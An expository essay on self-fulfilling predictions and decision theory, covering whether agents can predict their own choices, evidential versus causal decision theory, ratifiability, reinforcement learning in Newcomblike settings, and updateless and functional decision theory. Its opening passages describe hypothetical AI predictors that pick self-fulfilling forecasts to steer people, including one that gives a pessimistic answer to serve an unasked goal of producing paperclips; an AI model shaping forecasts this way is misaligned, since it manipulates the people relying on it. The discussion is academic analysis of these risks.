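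A small difference in how reliably people follow forecasts can also determine which action a predictor ends up forecasting. One participant in a forum discussion of self-fulfilling predictions imagined a predictor that repeatedly forecasts either A or B. A happens 99% of the time when forecast, and B always does. The predictor treats its forecasts as having no influence and keeps adjusting them to match the frequencies it sees, until it forecasts B every time. If each new version of the predictor copied the frequencies produced by the last one, the share of its forecasts that were A would halve about every 69 versions. This process doesn't depend on whether A or B is better for anyone. If the hiker occasionally hesitates on the safe path but never on the left one, such a predictor could gradually learn to send her left.

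That discussion concerned the Predict-O-Matic, an imaginary prediction machine in a story by Demski. The later *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* argues that such a machine could arrive at self-fulfilling answers even if it had not learned that it was predicting its own effects. It might have learned only that some device's forecasts always come true. Suppose the machine works through a scenario in which that device forecasts X and finds that the forecast would lead to Y. This contradicts the device's record, so the machine changes the forecast to Y, works out what that would lead to, and repeats the process until the forecast and the outcome agree. The same can happen if operators keep asking the same question and each answer takes into account their reaction to the last one.

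Another participant gave an example in which the answer serves an end that nobody asked for. The machine has no desire for paperclips, but its rough model of itself is "this box makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips". Someone asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a hundred years. The answer will affect how much effort they put into protecting the records, so any of several answers would prove accurate if given. The machine uses its model of itself to predict which one it will give. A pessimistic answer would make people keep more on paper, which means more paperclips, so the machine gives the lowest probability that would prove correct.

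A predictor may be unable to make a forecast that is both accurate and good for the people who hear it. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) examines groups whose members each decide whether to cooperate after hearing a forecast of what everyone will do. If success always requires more than one cooperator, a forecast that nobody will cooperate is self-fulfilling. In one of the paper's examples, it is the only self-fulfilling forecast, and the only forecast that would lead the whole group to succeed would turn out to be false.

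*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* suggests asking the machine what would happen if people ignored its predictions and those of any similar machine. People could then ask what would happen if they took a particular action. The hiker, for example, could ask what would happen if she took the left path, instead of asking which path she will take. The answer can then depend on the marsh. She has to word the question carefully, because if the predictor assumes that she would take the left path only after testing it with her pole, it can truthfully answer that she would get across.

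## Whether an agent can predict its own choice while making it

The walker and the hiker both start from a belief about what they will do. Some philosophers hold that nobody should have such a belief while still deciding. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that people should not use probabilities for their own options when making a decision. Isaac Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) defends a similar position. If they are right, the walker's argument fails at step 2, because she cannot use "I will cross" as a premise until she has decided whether to cross, and by then she no longer needs it to make the decision.

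Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), separates two versions of the claim that an agent cannot predict her own choice while deliberating. The weak thesis is that she does not give any of her options a probability of zero or one, and the strong thesis is that she gives them no probability at all. The weak thesis is enough to rule out a walker's inference that the road is clear because she is certain to cross. The strong thesis also rules out the inference that the road is probably clear because she will probably cross.

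Neither Spohn's thesis nor Levi's limits what onlookers may predict about an agent's choice. Askell treats that as a separate question in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, and illustrates it with Bob, a rebellious agent who defies every prediction announced to him. Spohn and Levi would object to Bob predicting his own choice while making it, even if he were happy to do whatever he heard predicted.

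### The argument from betting odds

Decision theorists often measure probabilities by bets. If someone would pay at most 70 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, she gives rain a probability of 70%. Spohn argues that this method fails when people bet on their own actions.

Suppose a diner values white wine at $4 more than red. Someone offers her a bet that costs $10 and pays $15 if she drinks the red. She would gain $5, which is more than the $4 she loses by drinking red, so she should take the bet and order the red. A second bet costs $4 and pays $6. The ratio of price to prize is the same, but she would gain only $2, so she should refuse the bet and order the white. Her response depends on the gain and not on the odds, so no betting ratio measures how likely she thinks she is to drink red. Spohn concludes that she has no probability for it.

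Rabinowicz notes that the diner should take the first bet only if she is confident that she will then order the red. If she is certain of this because she is certain that she is rational, she already has the kind of certainty about her choices that the weak thesis forbids. In a more careful version of the argument, the offer only makes red more likely, so the bet changes the probability it was meant to measure. But a bet on what she will drink next Tuesday would do the same, and Levi allows people to assign probabilities to their later choices.

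The problem may lie with using bets to measure confidence, since a bet can change the confidence it is meant to measure. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek says he is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. If he stood to win a million dollars for falling asleep, he would be much less confident, because he can picture himself pounding his pillow at five in the morning. This doesn't show that he had no opinion about his sleep before anyone offered him the money.

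Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that would measure the diner's probability without disturbing it. She agrees to trade a bet on red at a fixed price, without knowing whether she will have to buy or sell it. Suppose the bet pays $10 if she drinks red, and the price is $6. If her probability of drinking red is *p*, she expects to gain 10p − 6 dollars as the buyer and 6 − 10p dollars as the seller. One of these amounts is negative unless both are zero, which happens only when *p* is 60%. If she judges the deal by its worse side, she accepts it only when the price matches her probability. Because she doesn't know which side she will be on, the deal gives her no new reason to order either wine. Rabinowicz admits that such complete uncertainty is rare, so the arrangement is more a way of making sense of the diner's probability than a practical test.

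### Levi's argument from empty principles

Levi combines the bet and the dinner into one choice. Suppose the diner prefers white wine, and a bet that she will order it pays $10 if she does. At any price up to $10, taking the bet and ordering the white is at least as good as any other option. Her fair price for the bet is therefore $10, so her probability of choosing white is 100%. In general, an agent who has betting probabilities for her options must be certain that she will choose one that her principles permit.

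Levi adds that an action is not an option for an agent who is certain she won't do it. If she is certain she will follow her principles, her only options are the ones they permit, so the principles never rule anything out. He concludes that she should not assign probabilities to her own choices if she wants her principles to guide her choice, though he does not say that an agent who assigns them contradicts herself.

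Similarly, once the walker assumes that whatever she does will be safe, her rule against unsafe actions no longer excludes any action.

Rabinowicz replies that someone can be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be ready to pull out and accelerate, but she should not accelerate if she doubts that she will pull out. Similarly, the diner may be ready to order the white wine and bet on it at $10, but refuse the bet if she has any doubt about what she will order. Levi answers that ordering and betting together is one of her options in his example, so that doubt does not arise. He says that a diner who considers the bet on its own is no longer deliberating about the wine.

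Hájek also objects that a rational agent need not be certain that she will choose rationally, since her evidence about her own rationality is rarely that good. Even if she were certain, she might need time to work out which option is rational. And a diner who is certain that she will order the red wine can still order the white. The same is true of the walker at the kerb, who can stay where she is even if she fully believes that she will cross.

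### Evidence about one's own choice

Another argument for the ban, from the philosopher Huw Price, is that an agent has no evidence, from her own point of view, about how she will choose. Hájek replies that she usually has more evidence than anyone else. She knows how she chose in the past, as onlookers may, but she can also notice which way she is leaning. Here he draws on James Joyce, whose central point is that an agent gains evidence about her choice by making it. As she makes up her mind to cross, she gains a reason to believe that she will cross, and this reason outweighs whatever her past choices suggested. On this view, she can have beliefs about her choice throughout her deliberation and revise them as she makes up her mind.

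Hájek also argues that the ban has odd consequences. Suppose someone reads a detailed description of an agent facing a decision, estimates how likely each choice is, and then discovers that she is the agent. The ban would require her to give up her estimates at that moment, which would be strange. Or suppose that, while still deliberating, she learns what probability an expert gives to her choosing a certain option. Normally she should adopt the expert's figure, but under the ban she should have none. The walker is in this position when she hears her predictor's forecast.

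The ban would also spread to her beliefs about the road. Take the walker who always looks, with the figures used earlier. The road is clear 70% of the time overall, 99.6% of the times that she crosses, and 2.3% of the times that she stays on the kerb. Together these figures fix how often she crosses:

P(cross) = (0.70 − 0.023) / (0.996 − 0.023) ≈ 69.6%.

She would have to give up one of the other three figures to avoid having a probability for crossing. If she gave up the first, she could not say, while deciding whether to cross, how likely the road was to be clear. Rabinowicz notes that the strong thesis does extend in this way to every event whose probability depends on the agent's choice.

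### What remains of the ban

Spohn has a simpler argument that does not involve bets. An agent chooses the option she likes best, however probable it is, so she has no use for the probabilities of her options. Rabinowicz replies that this is no reason to exclude them. They do no harm, and they may help her spend less time on options she is unlikely to take. They can also matter when her growing inclination towards one option is evidence that another would be better. This complication leads to the idea of a ratifiable action.

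Stephen White keeps one part of Spohn's argument in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* (2020). Suppose you are deciding whether to get up, and you think you will probably stay in bed. If you treat this prediction as a reason to get up, then the more weight you give it, the less likely you are to stay in bed, and the reason disappears. Treating it as a reason to stay makes no more sense. You regard the choice as yours, so you must also think you can prove the prediction wrong.

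How much of the dispute remains after that may depend on definitions. Liu and Price, in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, argue that the ban holds if probability is defined by what an agent would do, as the philosopher Frank Ramsey defined it, but fails if that definition is trivially extended. They also think Joyce is closer to the ban than he appears. He holds that a deliberating agent who regards herself as free need not match her beliefs about her own action to the evidence she had beforehand, which Liu and Price regard as the ban in different words. Katia Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction: it's complicated* (2016), agrees with Hájek that some arguments for the ban are bad, but thinks he has overlooked its most plausible version and the best argument for it.

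White's point is the safest to keep, but it does not by itself rule out the walker's argument. She treats the probability that she will cross as evidence that the road is clear, not as a reason to cross, and a clear road would be a good reason. To find her mistake, we still have to ask whether her crossing would be evidence of a clear road if she crossed because of this argument. The ban is therefore a poor defence against the circular argument. Its strong form would rule out her argument, but also much ordinary thinking about the road, and its more defensible form allows step 2.

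### Professor Procrastinate

Even defenders of the ban allow an agent to predict choices she will make later. The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, who is invited by an editor to write a review. It would be best if he accepted and wrote it, but he knows himself well enough to predict that he won't write it. Declining would be better than accepting and not writing it.

If writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 4 and accepting without writing is worth 0, a professor with a 20% chance of writing it after accepting should decline, because accepting has an expected value of only 2. With a 50% chance, he should accept, because the expected value rises to 5. He can properly use this prediction because it is about whether he will write the review, and he is deciding only whether to accept.

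The philosopher Berislav Marušić objects that people who predict what they should be deciding treat a matter that is up to them as if it were not. White replies with the example of someone who considers phoning her mother on Mother's Day but sends an email instead, because she expects to say something cruel once they are talking. She does not deny that the cruelty would be her own doing, but she doubts that a resolution to be kind, made before the call, would last through it.

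White nevertheless thinks such reasoning has limits that an expected-value calculation does not capture. In one example, a friend tells Pierre an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to reveal this one eventually, so he reveals it now, while doing so will raise his standing with a popular crowd. If he really would betray his friend anyway, the calculation supports telling the secret now, just as it supports sending the email. White answers that loyalty to the friend already outweighed the popularity, and the prediction gives Pierre no new reason to tell. The person who sends the email is managing an expected failure, whereas Pierre is going along with his. White therefore proposes a constraint against opportunism, which forbids people to use their own expected wrongdoing or imprudence to get benefits that a better or stronger-willed person would have to give up.

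Telling the secret can be justified. In a variant that White accepts, Pierre tells it now because he would otherwise let it out later, when it would do his friend far more damage.

Suppose the walker knows that she tends not to look when a good predictor tells her that she will cross. She could use this self-prediction to manage the failure, by switching the predictor off before she reaches the road or by taking a footbridge. She could also use it to give in to the failure, by reasoning that she is bound to skip looking sooner or later, so she may as well save the time today.

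### Predicting that one will do the right thing

In the original argument, the walker expects to cross only because crossing is safe, and she predicts no failure. Pamela Hieronymi's draft paper *Prediction and Decision* (April 2026) examines "happy cases" like this, in which people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do.

Hieronymi distinguishes predicting one's own action, which depends on evidence about whether one will do it, from deciding whether to act, which depends on the considerations for and against doing it. In one example, neuroscientists implant a chip in a volunteer's brain and tell him that they will make him go for a walk at lunchtime. He believes them, but this belief won't make him walk, and he still has to decide to walk if he is to do so intentionally.

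She argues that he can make this decision while remaining certain of what it will be. She thinks people who disagree confuse being certain of an outcome with being unable to affect it. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of a fatal illness, so the outcome is uncertain even though no decision of hers can change it. Someone else may be certain that she will marry her partner, even though that depends entirely on her deciding to.

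An opponent could say that the agent is certain only because she has in effect decided already. Hieronymi therefore considers a prediction made by someone else. In her example, your best friend is confident that you will adopt a child, and you trust her enough to be confident too. But the decision is momentous, and you have not yet come to see the reasons as she expects you to. As you begin to see them that way, you become more sure that she knows you well, and you don't have to set her prediction aside. If this description is right, even the weak thesis is false.

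The case also shows where the walker goes wrong. Suppose you reasoned that your friend expected you to find good reasons, so the reasons must be good, and you signed the papers without thinking the adoption through. Her prediction would come true, but she based it on reasons she expected you to find by deliberating, and you would never have found them.

Hieronymi allows an agent's prediction of her own action to be a reason for a step she takes before it. A witness may agree to testify partly because she is certain she will tell the truth on the stand. Her reasoning is sound as long as her honesty doesn't depend on her doubting that she will be honest.

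### Intentions as self-fulfilling beliefs

So far the agent has based her prediction on evidence, such as a record or a friend's word. In 1989 the philosopher J. David Velleman argued that an agent can also simply adopt a belief about what she will do, and that forming an intention is adopting such a belief. On his account, people want to know what they are doing. Someone who stops in the street because she has forgotten where she was going wants to remember before she moves on. This desire makes people tend to do what they expect to do, so believing "I will go to the library" can cause someone to go there.

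Paul Grice had already raised a difficulty for views of this kind in 1971. A person normally needs evidence to believe something about the future. If intending to go to the library includes believing that she will go, she seems to need evidence that she will go before she forms the intention. But her going depends on the intention she has not yet formed. Believing it anyway because she would like it to be true looks like wishful thinking. Rae Langton developed this objection against Velleman in 2004 and compared intentions, as he describes them, to acts of faith.

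Velleman replies that people need prior evidence because beliefs formed without it are likely to be false, and a belief that makes itself true does not carry this risk. As soon as the agent holds such a belief, she has evidence for it, since she knows that her beliefs of this kind tend to come true. The objection still has some force, because she has this evidence only once she holds the belief. Beforehand, "I will go to the library" and "I will stay at home" are equally well supported, and whichever she adopted would come true. Velleman regards this latitude as part of the freedom to choose.

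Hieronymi defends a similar permission on different grounds. Borrowing an idea from the philosopher Tyler Burge, she suggests that people are entitled by default to rely on their own agency. Until something shows they are wrong, they may conclude directly from their reasons for an action that they will do it, without first collecting evidence that they are reliable.

On Velleman's account, the walker may believe "I will cross" without prior evidence because the belief helps to make her cross. But her belief that the road is clear does not affect the traffic.

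She might try to extend the permission through the reliability premise: "I will cross, and I cross only when the road is clear, so it is clear." If this worked, she could choose what to believe about the traffic, because she is free to adopt either "I will cross" or "I will stay", and adopting the first would entitle her to believe that no lorry was coming. That would be the wishful thinking that worried Grice, and Velleman's defence would not cover it, because believing that no lorry is coming does not make it true.

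The permission also undermines the premise she needs for this inference. If she may adopt the belief "I will cross" whatever the traffic is doing, the road will be clear for only 70% of the crossings that begin this way. She could restore the premise by adopting the belief only after looking, but then she would already know whether the road is clear. Before looking, she can safely adopt a different belief, "I will look, and I will cross if the road is clear". She can make that belief true too, and it doesn't assume that no lorry is coming.

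## How evidential, causal and policy-based theories judge the action

A driver can take a fast road or a slow road to a town. Arriving safely is worth 10 to her by the fast road and 8 by the slow road, and an accident on either is worth −100. From the season and the recent weather, she estimates that the fast road is safe with probability 0.4 and the slow road with probability 0.99. Before she sets out, a predictor with an excellent record tells her that she will take the fast road.

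About 99% of the roads she has taken in the past were safe, because she always phoned the road office before choosing. Today she has not phoned. If she relies on the reliability premise and applies her 99% record to whichever road she might take, she gets:

- Fast road: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9.
- Slow road: 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × (−100) = 6.92.

So she takes the fast road. If she uses her estimates for the roads themselves, she gets:

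- Fast road: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−100) = −56.
- Slow road: 6.92, as before.

Now the slow road is far better. The two calculations differ only in the probability that the fast road is safe, which must exceed 97.2% for the fast road to be better.

### Which probability each theory uses

Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an action by what the agent can expect it to bring about. Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges it by how good the agent would expect the world to be, given that she takes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* contrasts efficacious acts, which help to produce good outcomes, with auspicious acts, which are signs of good outcomes. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out the two formulas. Each adds up the value of an action *A* in every possible state of the world *S*, weighted by a probability:

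- CDT: the sum of P(S) × the value of A in S.
- EDT: the sum of P(S given A) × the value of A in S.

CDT's formula requires states that the action cannot influence. The driver's choice doesn't move any rocks, so CDT uses her 0.4 for the fast road and recommends the slow one.

EDT also gives −56 for the fast road and recommends the slow road. The probability in its formula has to reflect everything the agent knows, and the driver knows that she hasn't phoned. The first calculation used her record, in which 99% of the roads she took were safe, but that record, like the walker's, doesn't apply here. For a trip on the fast road without a call, her best estimate is still 0.4.

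The theories disagree when an action remains a sign of something it doesn't cause. In Newcomb's problem, taking only the closed box is a sign that it holds $1 million. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, as Huttegger supposes, the expected value under EDT is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. CDT recommends taking both, because the contents are already fixed and the second box adds $1,000 either way.

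In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow describes a choice between two boxes, Lefty and Righty, that always hold equal amounts. A perfectly accurate predictor has put $100 in each if it expected the chooser to take Lefty, and $10 in each if it expected Righty. According to evidential decision theory, it is worth paying up to $90 to take Lefty. According to causal decision theory, the boxes are equally good, because switching would never change what the chooser gets. Gallow thinks Lefty is tempting because people confuse control over what they have reason to believe with control over the money. He suggests imagining a friend who can see into the boxes and would see no point in paying for Lefty. Similarly, someone who could see rocks on the fast road would not be reassured to hear that the driver was about to take it.

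Another of Gallow's examples is closer to the agent's argument. One of two Christmas presents contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. An oracle who reliably reports what will happen tells you that the present you are about to put a sticker on contains the toy. You might then put the sticker on your own present so that it will be the one with the toy. Gallow assumes that the contents would have been the same wherever you put the sticker, so under CDT you have no reason to put it on either present. An EDT agent who trusted the oracle would put it on her own present.

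Suppose an oracle told the driver that the road she takes will turn out to be safe, and she could trust this whichever road she chose. EDT would then value the fast road at 10 and the slow one at 8, and she would take the fast road and arrive safely. This oracle would give her information about present conditions, whereas her actual predictor has told her only which road she will take.

The announcement causes another problem for EDT. If the driver is certain that she will take the fast road, she gives taking the slow road a probability of zero. Probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are normally undefined, so she can't calculate a value for the slow road. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that leaving a little uncertainty may not help. In their example, an agent is almost certain to take a poor action and would take the best one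 only if cosmic rays hit it. Given that it takes the best action, it should conclude that it has been damaged and pay to be reset, which makes the best action look worse than it is. The driver could likewise conclude that she would take the slow road only if she were too confused to drive well.

### The tickle defence

In the early 1980s, the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a sufficiently self-aware EDT agent would choose as CDT recommends. The standard example supposes that smoking is harmless but a gene causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Smoking is then evidence of the gene, so EDT seems to advise people to give up a harmless pleasure. Eells replied that the gene can influence a rational person's choice only through her beliefs and desires, so once she knows how much she likes cigarettes, her choice gives her no further evidence about the gene.

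This reply is known as the tickle defence, after an imagined tickle in the finger that would tell the chooser in Newcomb's problem whether the million was there. Eells's "metatickle" is a statement of the agent's own beliefs and desires. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument for a common cause *C*, an action *A*, a state of the world *S* and a metatickle *T*:

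1. C affects the choice only through the beliefs and desires that T describes, so P(A given T and C) = P(A given T and not C).
2. The agent knows T, so for her P(A given C) = P(A given not C).
3. Probabilistic independence runs both ways, so P(C given A) = P(C given not A).
4. A was evidence about S only because of C, so P(S given A and T) = P(S given T).

Decision theorists say that T "screens off" the action from S, meaning that once the agent knows T, the action gives her no further evidence about S.

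On an ordinary day, the driver phones the road office, whose reports are right 99% of the time, and takes the fast road only if the office reports that it is safe. By the same calculation as for the bystander at the kerb, someone who knows only that she took the fast road should think it 98.5% likely to be safe. She can be just as confident once she hears the report, and choosing the road gives her no further evidence. Today she has no report. She knows that her inclination to take the fast road comes from the announcement and her own record, neither of which depends on whether rocks have fallen. So she should think the road 40% likely to be safe both before and after she chooses it.

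She can avoid the mistake without perfect self-knowledge. Suppose she can't remember whether she phoned, and isn't sure whether her inclination comes from a good report or from the circular argument. Suppose the fast road is 99% likely to be safe in the first case and 40% in the second. Even a 4% chance that the inclination comes from the argument lowers the probability of safety to 96.6%, which makes the slow road better.

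The defence is weaker when agents know less about themselves. David Lewis accepted that a fully rational agent could not face a Newcomb problem if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but he thought decision theory should also guide people who are only partly rational. Their choices may depend on something other than their beliefs and desires, or they may be unable to tell how strong those are. For example, the driver may have half-heard a weather bulletin that influences her without her noticing. Her choice would then give her evidence about the road that she could not get by introspection. But if she acts on the result of a calculation, the calculation determines which road she takes, and the bulletin may no longer affect her choice.

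Huttegger replies to Lewis that a comparison of theories should consider agents who can follow them. He says that an agent acts with "integrity" if her choice depends only on her probabilities, her values and a decision rule she endorses. An agent whose metatickle fails to screen off her actions believes that something else is influencing her, so she doesn't regard herself as acting with integrity. He grants that this belief can be rational, for instance if she thinks the predictor knows more than she does about how she decides.

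Even with full introspection, deliberation may stop too early. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled a chooser in Newcomb's problem who becomes more confident of taking whichever option currently looks better by EDT. As she becomes nearly certain of taking one box, she learns more about her inclinations, so her choice becomes weaker evidence about the million. The two options have equal value when the million is only 0.1 percentage points more likely given one box than given both. She stops deliberating at that point, still not quite sure that she will take one box. Huttegger objects that she has no reason to stop while her choice still carries information. In his model she keeps examining her own attitudes and ends up taking both boxes, as CDT recommends.

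However, *Defenses and conservative revisions of evidential decision theories* (1988) argues that even ideal EDT and CDT agents who attend to their metatickles would choose differently in some problems where neither option is better in every state. Neither of the driver's options is better in every state, since the fast road is better if it is safe and worse if it isn't. The tickle defence still works for her because she knows why she wants to take the fast road.

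### Predictions that change the danger

So far the predictor has had no effect on the roads. Suppose instead that it sends a crew to clear the road it expects the driver to take, and that the crew makes that road completely safe. If the predictor announces that she will take the fast road, she has a sound reason to take it, because the crew has cleared it. She doesn't have to assume that she takes only safe roads.

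The ratifiability test takes such effects into account. The agent supposes that she is certain to take an action, works out what this implies about the predictor and the roads, and compares all her options using those beliefs. If the action still looks best, it is ratifiable. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea, and *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms, 1990) describes it as an equilibrium concept for individual decisions. The table shows the test applied to three predictors, the last of which causes an accident on whichever road it predicts.

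| What the predictor does | Values if she is certain to take the fast road | Values if she is certain to take the slow road | Ratifiable roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only makes a forecast | Fast −56, slow 6.92 | Fast −56, slow 6.92 | Slow |
| Clears the road it predicts | Fast 10, slow 6.92 | Fast −56, slow 8 | Both |
| Causes an accident on the road it predicts | Fast −100, slow 6.92 | Fast −56, slow −100 | Neither |

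The test gives the right answer in the first row only because it uses the driver's evidence about the roads. If she added the reliability premise, being certain to take the fast road would make her 99% confident that the road was safe. Ratifiability cannot correct that belief, so the fast road would look ratifiable at 8.9.

With the predictor that clears the road, both roads pass, although the fast one is worth 2 more. If she chooses before hearing an announcement, EDT recommends the fast road, because she can expect the crew to have cleared whichever road she takes. CDT's recommendation depends on how likely she already thinks she is to take the fast road. If that probability is *q*, the fast road is worth 10q − 56(1 − q) and the slow road 6.92q + 8(1 − q). CDT recommends the fast road only if *q* is above about 95.4%, so a CDT driver who starts out undecided will settle on the slow one.

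Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, offers a way for a CDT agent to do better. He distinguishes the decision from the action that follows it, and suggests that in Newcomb's problem the decision may cause both the action and the prediction. An agent who is committed early enough can then choose one box because of what that commitment causes. Similarly, if the predictor learns of the driver's decision before sending the crew, deciding on the fast road causes the crew to clear it. Spohn admits that it sounds strange for someone to have been committed all along without ever thinking about the matter.

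The third row has the structure of a well-known problem called Death in Damascus. Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people's movements reliably, has already chosen the city where he expects her to be. Khan gives survival a value of 10 and fleeing a cost of 1:

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
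| She stays | 0 | 10 |
| She flees | 9 | −1 |

If she is certain to stay, she expects Death in Damascus, and fleeing looks better by 9 to 0. If she is certain to flee, she expects him in Aleppo, and staying looks better by 10 to −1, so neither choice is ratifiable. Under EDT, she should stay, because she expects to die either way and fleeing would lower her payoff from 0 to −1. Under CDT, her preference depends on where she expects Death to be. The options are equally good when she thinks there is a 45% chance that he is in Aleppo, and in versions of CDT that model deliberation, she arrives at a probability of fleeing slightly below one half.

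*Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* argues that this instability is not a problem for CDT. It is a problem for the tickle defence, though. Khan applied Huttegger's model to Death in Damascus and found that it doesn't reliably make EDT and CDT agree. In Newcomb's problem, deliberation reaches the same choice no matter how the agent's self-knowledge grows, but in Death in Damascus the result can depend on how it grows.

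In Arbital's *Death in Damascus*, Death has foreseen that the woman will choose a city where she will die in an accident, but he does not follow her there. Her choice is just as unstable in this version, because whichever city she settles on, she learns that going there will kill her.

### What a learning agent can settle on

In 2021, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues showed in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that ratifiability also limits what some learning systems can end up doing. They studied value-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. In their environments, the reward can depend on the system's policy as well as on its action. In an example they give, drivers who know that self-driving cars are cautious cut in front of them more often, which makes cautious driving less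 rewarding than it was when nobody expected it.

Their main theorem has two conditions. In the long run, the system must almost always take an action that it estimates to be best or nearly best. If its policy converges, its estimates must also become accurate for that policy, including for actions it rarely takes. Under these conditions, any policy it converges to is ratifiable in the situations it keeps encountering, because if another action were better under that policy, the system would eventually discover this and switch to it.

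Suppose the predictor that clears roads forecasts a learning system's usual behaviour. If the system nearly always takes the slow road, the crew clears that road. The few trips when the system tries the fast road average −56, because no crew has been there. The system correctly learns that the fast road is a bad idea under its current policy, although it would earn 10 a trip if it always took it.

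Bell and colleagues give an example with more than one stable policy. Two players follow the same policy, and each earns 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise. Three policies are ratifiable: always choosing *a*, which earns 2; always choosing *b*, which earns 1; and choosing *a* with probability 1/3, which earns 2/3 on average. Since all three are ratifiable, something else must determine which one the system reaches.

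A ratifiable policy may also be worse than one that isn't. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5, but only taking both is ratifiable. A system that meets the theorem's conditions therefore cannot converge to the better policy.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a system will converge. In Death in Damascus, where Death predicts the policy but not the result of each random choice, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability one half. This is also the best policy, with an average reward of 5 in the version with no penalty for fleeing. But a common type of learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value never chooses evenly between the two cities, so it cannot converge to this policy. Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem in which another standard type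 of learner almost surely fails to converge.

### Choosing a policy instead of an action

Updateless decision theory (UDT) compares whole policies. An agent that follows it chooses the policy with the highest expected value according to the probabilities it had before making any observations. Suppose the driver can phone the road office at no cost, and compare her possible policies before any announcement:

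| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Always take the slow road | 6.92 |
| Phone, and take the fast road only if the office reports that it is safe | 7.50 |
| Obey a predictor that always announces the fast road | −56 |
| Obey a predictor that picks a road by tossing a coin | −24.54 |
| Obey a predictor that announces the fast road exactly when it is safe, and otherwise the slow road | 8.15 |

If she phones, she takes the fast road safely on 39.6% of days (0.4 × 0.99), has an accident on it on 0.6% (0.6 × 0.01), and takes the slow road, which is worth 6.92, on the remaining 59.8%. Phoning is worth 0.58 more than always taking the slow road, so it is worthwhile if the call costs her less than that.

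Obeying every announcement can be the best policy or the worst. As in the marsh example, a predictor's perfect record doesn't show which. If she knew her predictor was either the well-informed one or the one that always announces the fast road, obeying would be better than phoning only if she were at least about 99% sure it was the well-informed one.

EDT and CDT agents can make this comparison too, by treating the choice of a policy as an action they take in advance. The theories diverge when an agent reconsiders after receiving a message whose arrival depended on its policy. Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI system that trades shares and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can perfectly predict the system, sends it a demand for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the system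 will pay, or if there is a scandal and it won't. She explains all this to the system in the demand.

An EDT agent that receives the demand reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million instead of $150 million. But paying cannot prevent a scandal. An agent whose policy is to pay receives the demand whenever there is no scandal, and loses about $100.2 million on average. An agent whose policy is to refuse receives it only when there is a scandal, and loses $0.6 million on average. Soares and Fallenstein claim that Eells's defence does not apply here. A defender could reply that an agent that already knows it is inclined to pay can infer there is no scandal, and would learn nothing more about the scandal by refusing.

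CDT refuses this demand but accepts another, described by Soares and Fallenstein. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost both sides at least $150 million unless the agent pays her $100 million within a day. She will release it only if she is quite sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so a CDT agent pays. An agent with a policy of refusing never faces the virus.

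The same point applies to announcements of death. According to *Death in Damascus*, an updateless agent would first ask how Death decides whom to speak to. Death cannot warn everyone who is about to die naturally, however they would respond, because some would avoid dying if warned. So whether the woman hears the warning depends partly on her policy for responding to it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT), which is closely related to UDT. An FDT agent considers what would follow if its decision procedure gave a particular answer everywhere anyone runs or predicts that procedure. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* compares this to predicting what a calculator will show for 34 + 42. The calculator's answer and the prediction both depend on the same fact about addition, though neither causes the other. FDT recommends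 taking one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor's forecast depends on the agent's decision procedure in this way.

### The Bomb case

The philosopher William MacAskill objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that FDT can recommend an action the agent knows is disastrous. In his Bomb case, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of her and put a bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, left a note saying that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left.

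According to FDT, the agent should take Left, because if her decision procedure gave the answer "Left", the simulation would have given it too, and there would be no bomb. But she can see the bomb, so CDT and EDT both recommend Right. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must accept a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires an agent who is certain of each action's outcome to take the action with the best one.

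Abram Demski, replying in the comments, evaluates the policies by the probabilities the agent had before she saw the boxes. A policy of taking Left kills her once in a trillion trillion cases and otherwise costs nothing, whereas a policy of taking Right nearly always costs $100. Taking Left is therefore the better policy unless avoiding that death is worth more than 10²⁶ dollars. Demski compares an agent who complains on seeing the bomb to a gambler who made an excellent bet and lost. He accepts that this changes MacAskill's problem, which asks what to do once the bomb is in view.

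MacAskill also objects that judging by earlier probabilities could make people ignore what they have learned. Someone who once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since found she prefers hummus, should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that a policy can specify different actions for different discoveries, and "choose whichever you turn out to like" was the best policy from the start. For the same reason, a driver who follows UDT need not ignore a report from the road office.

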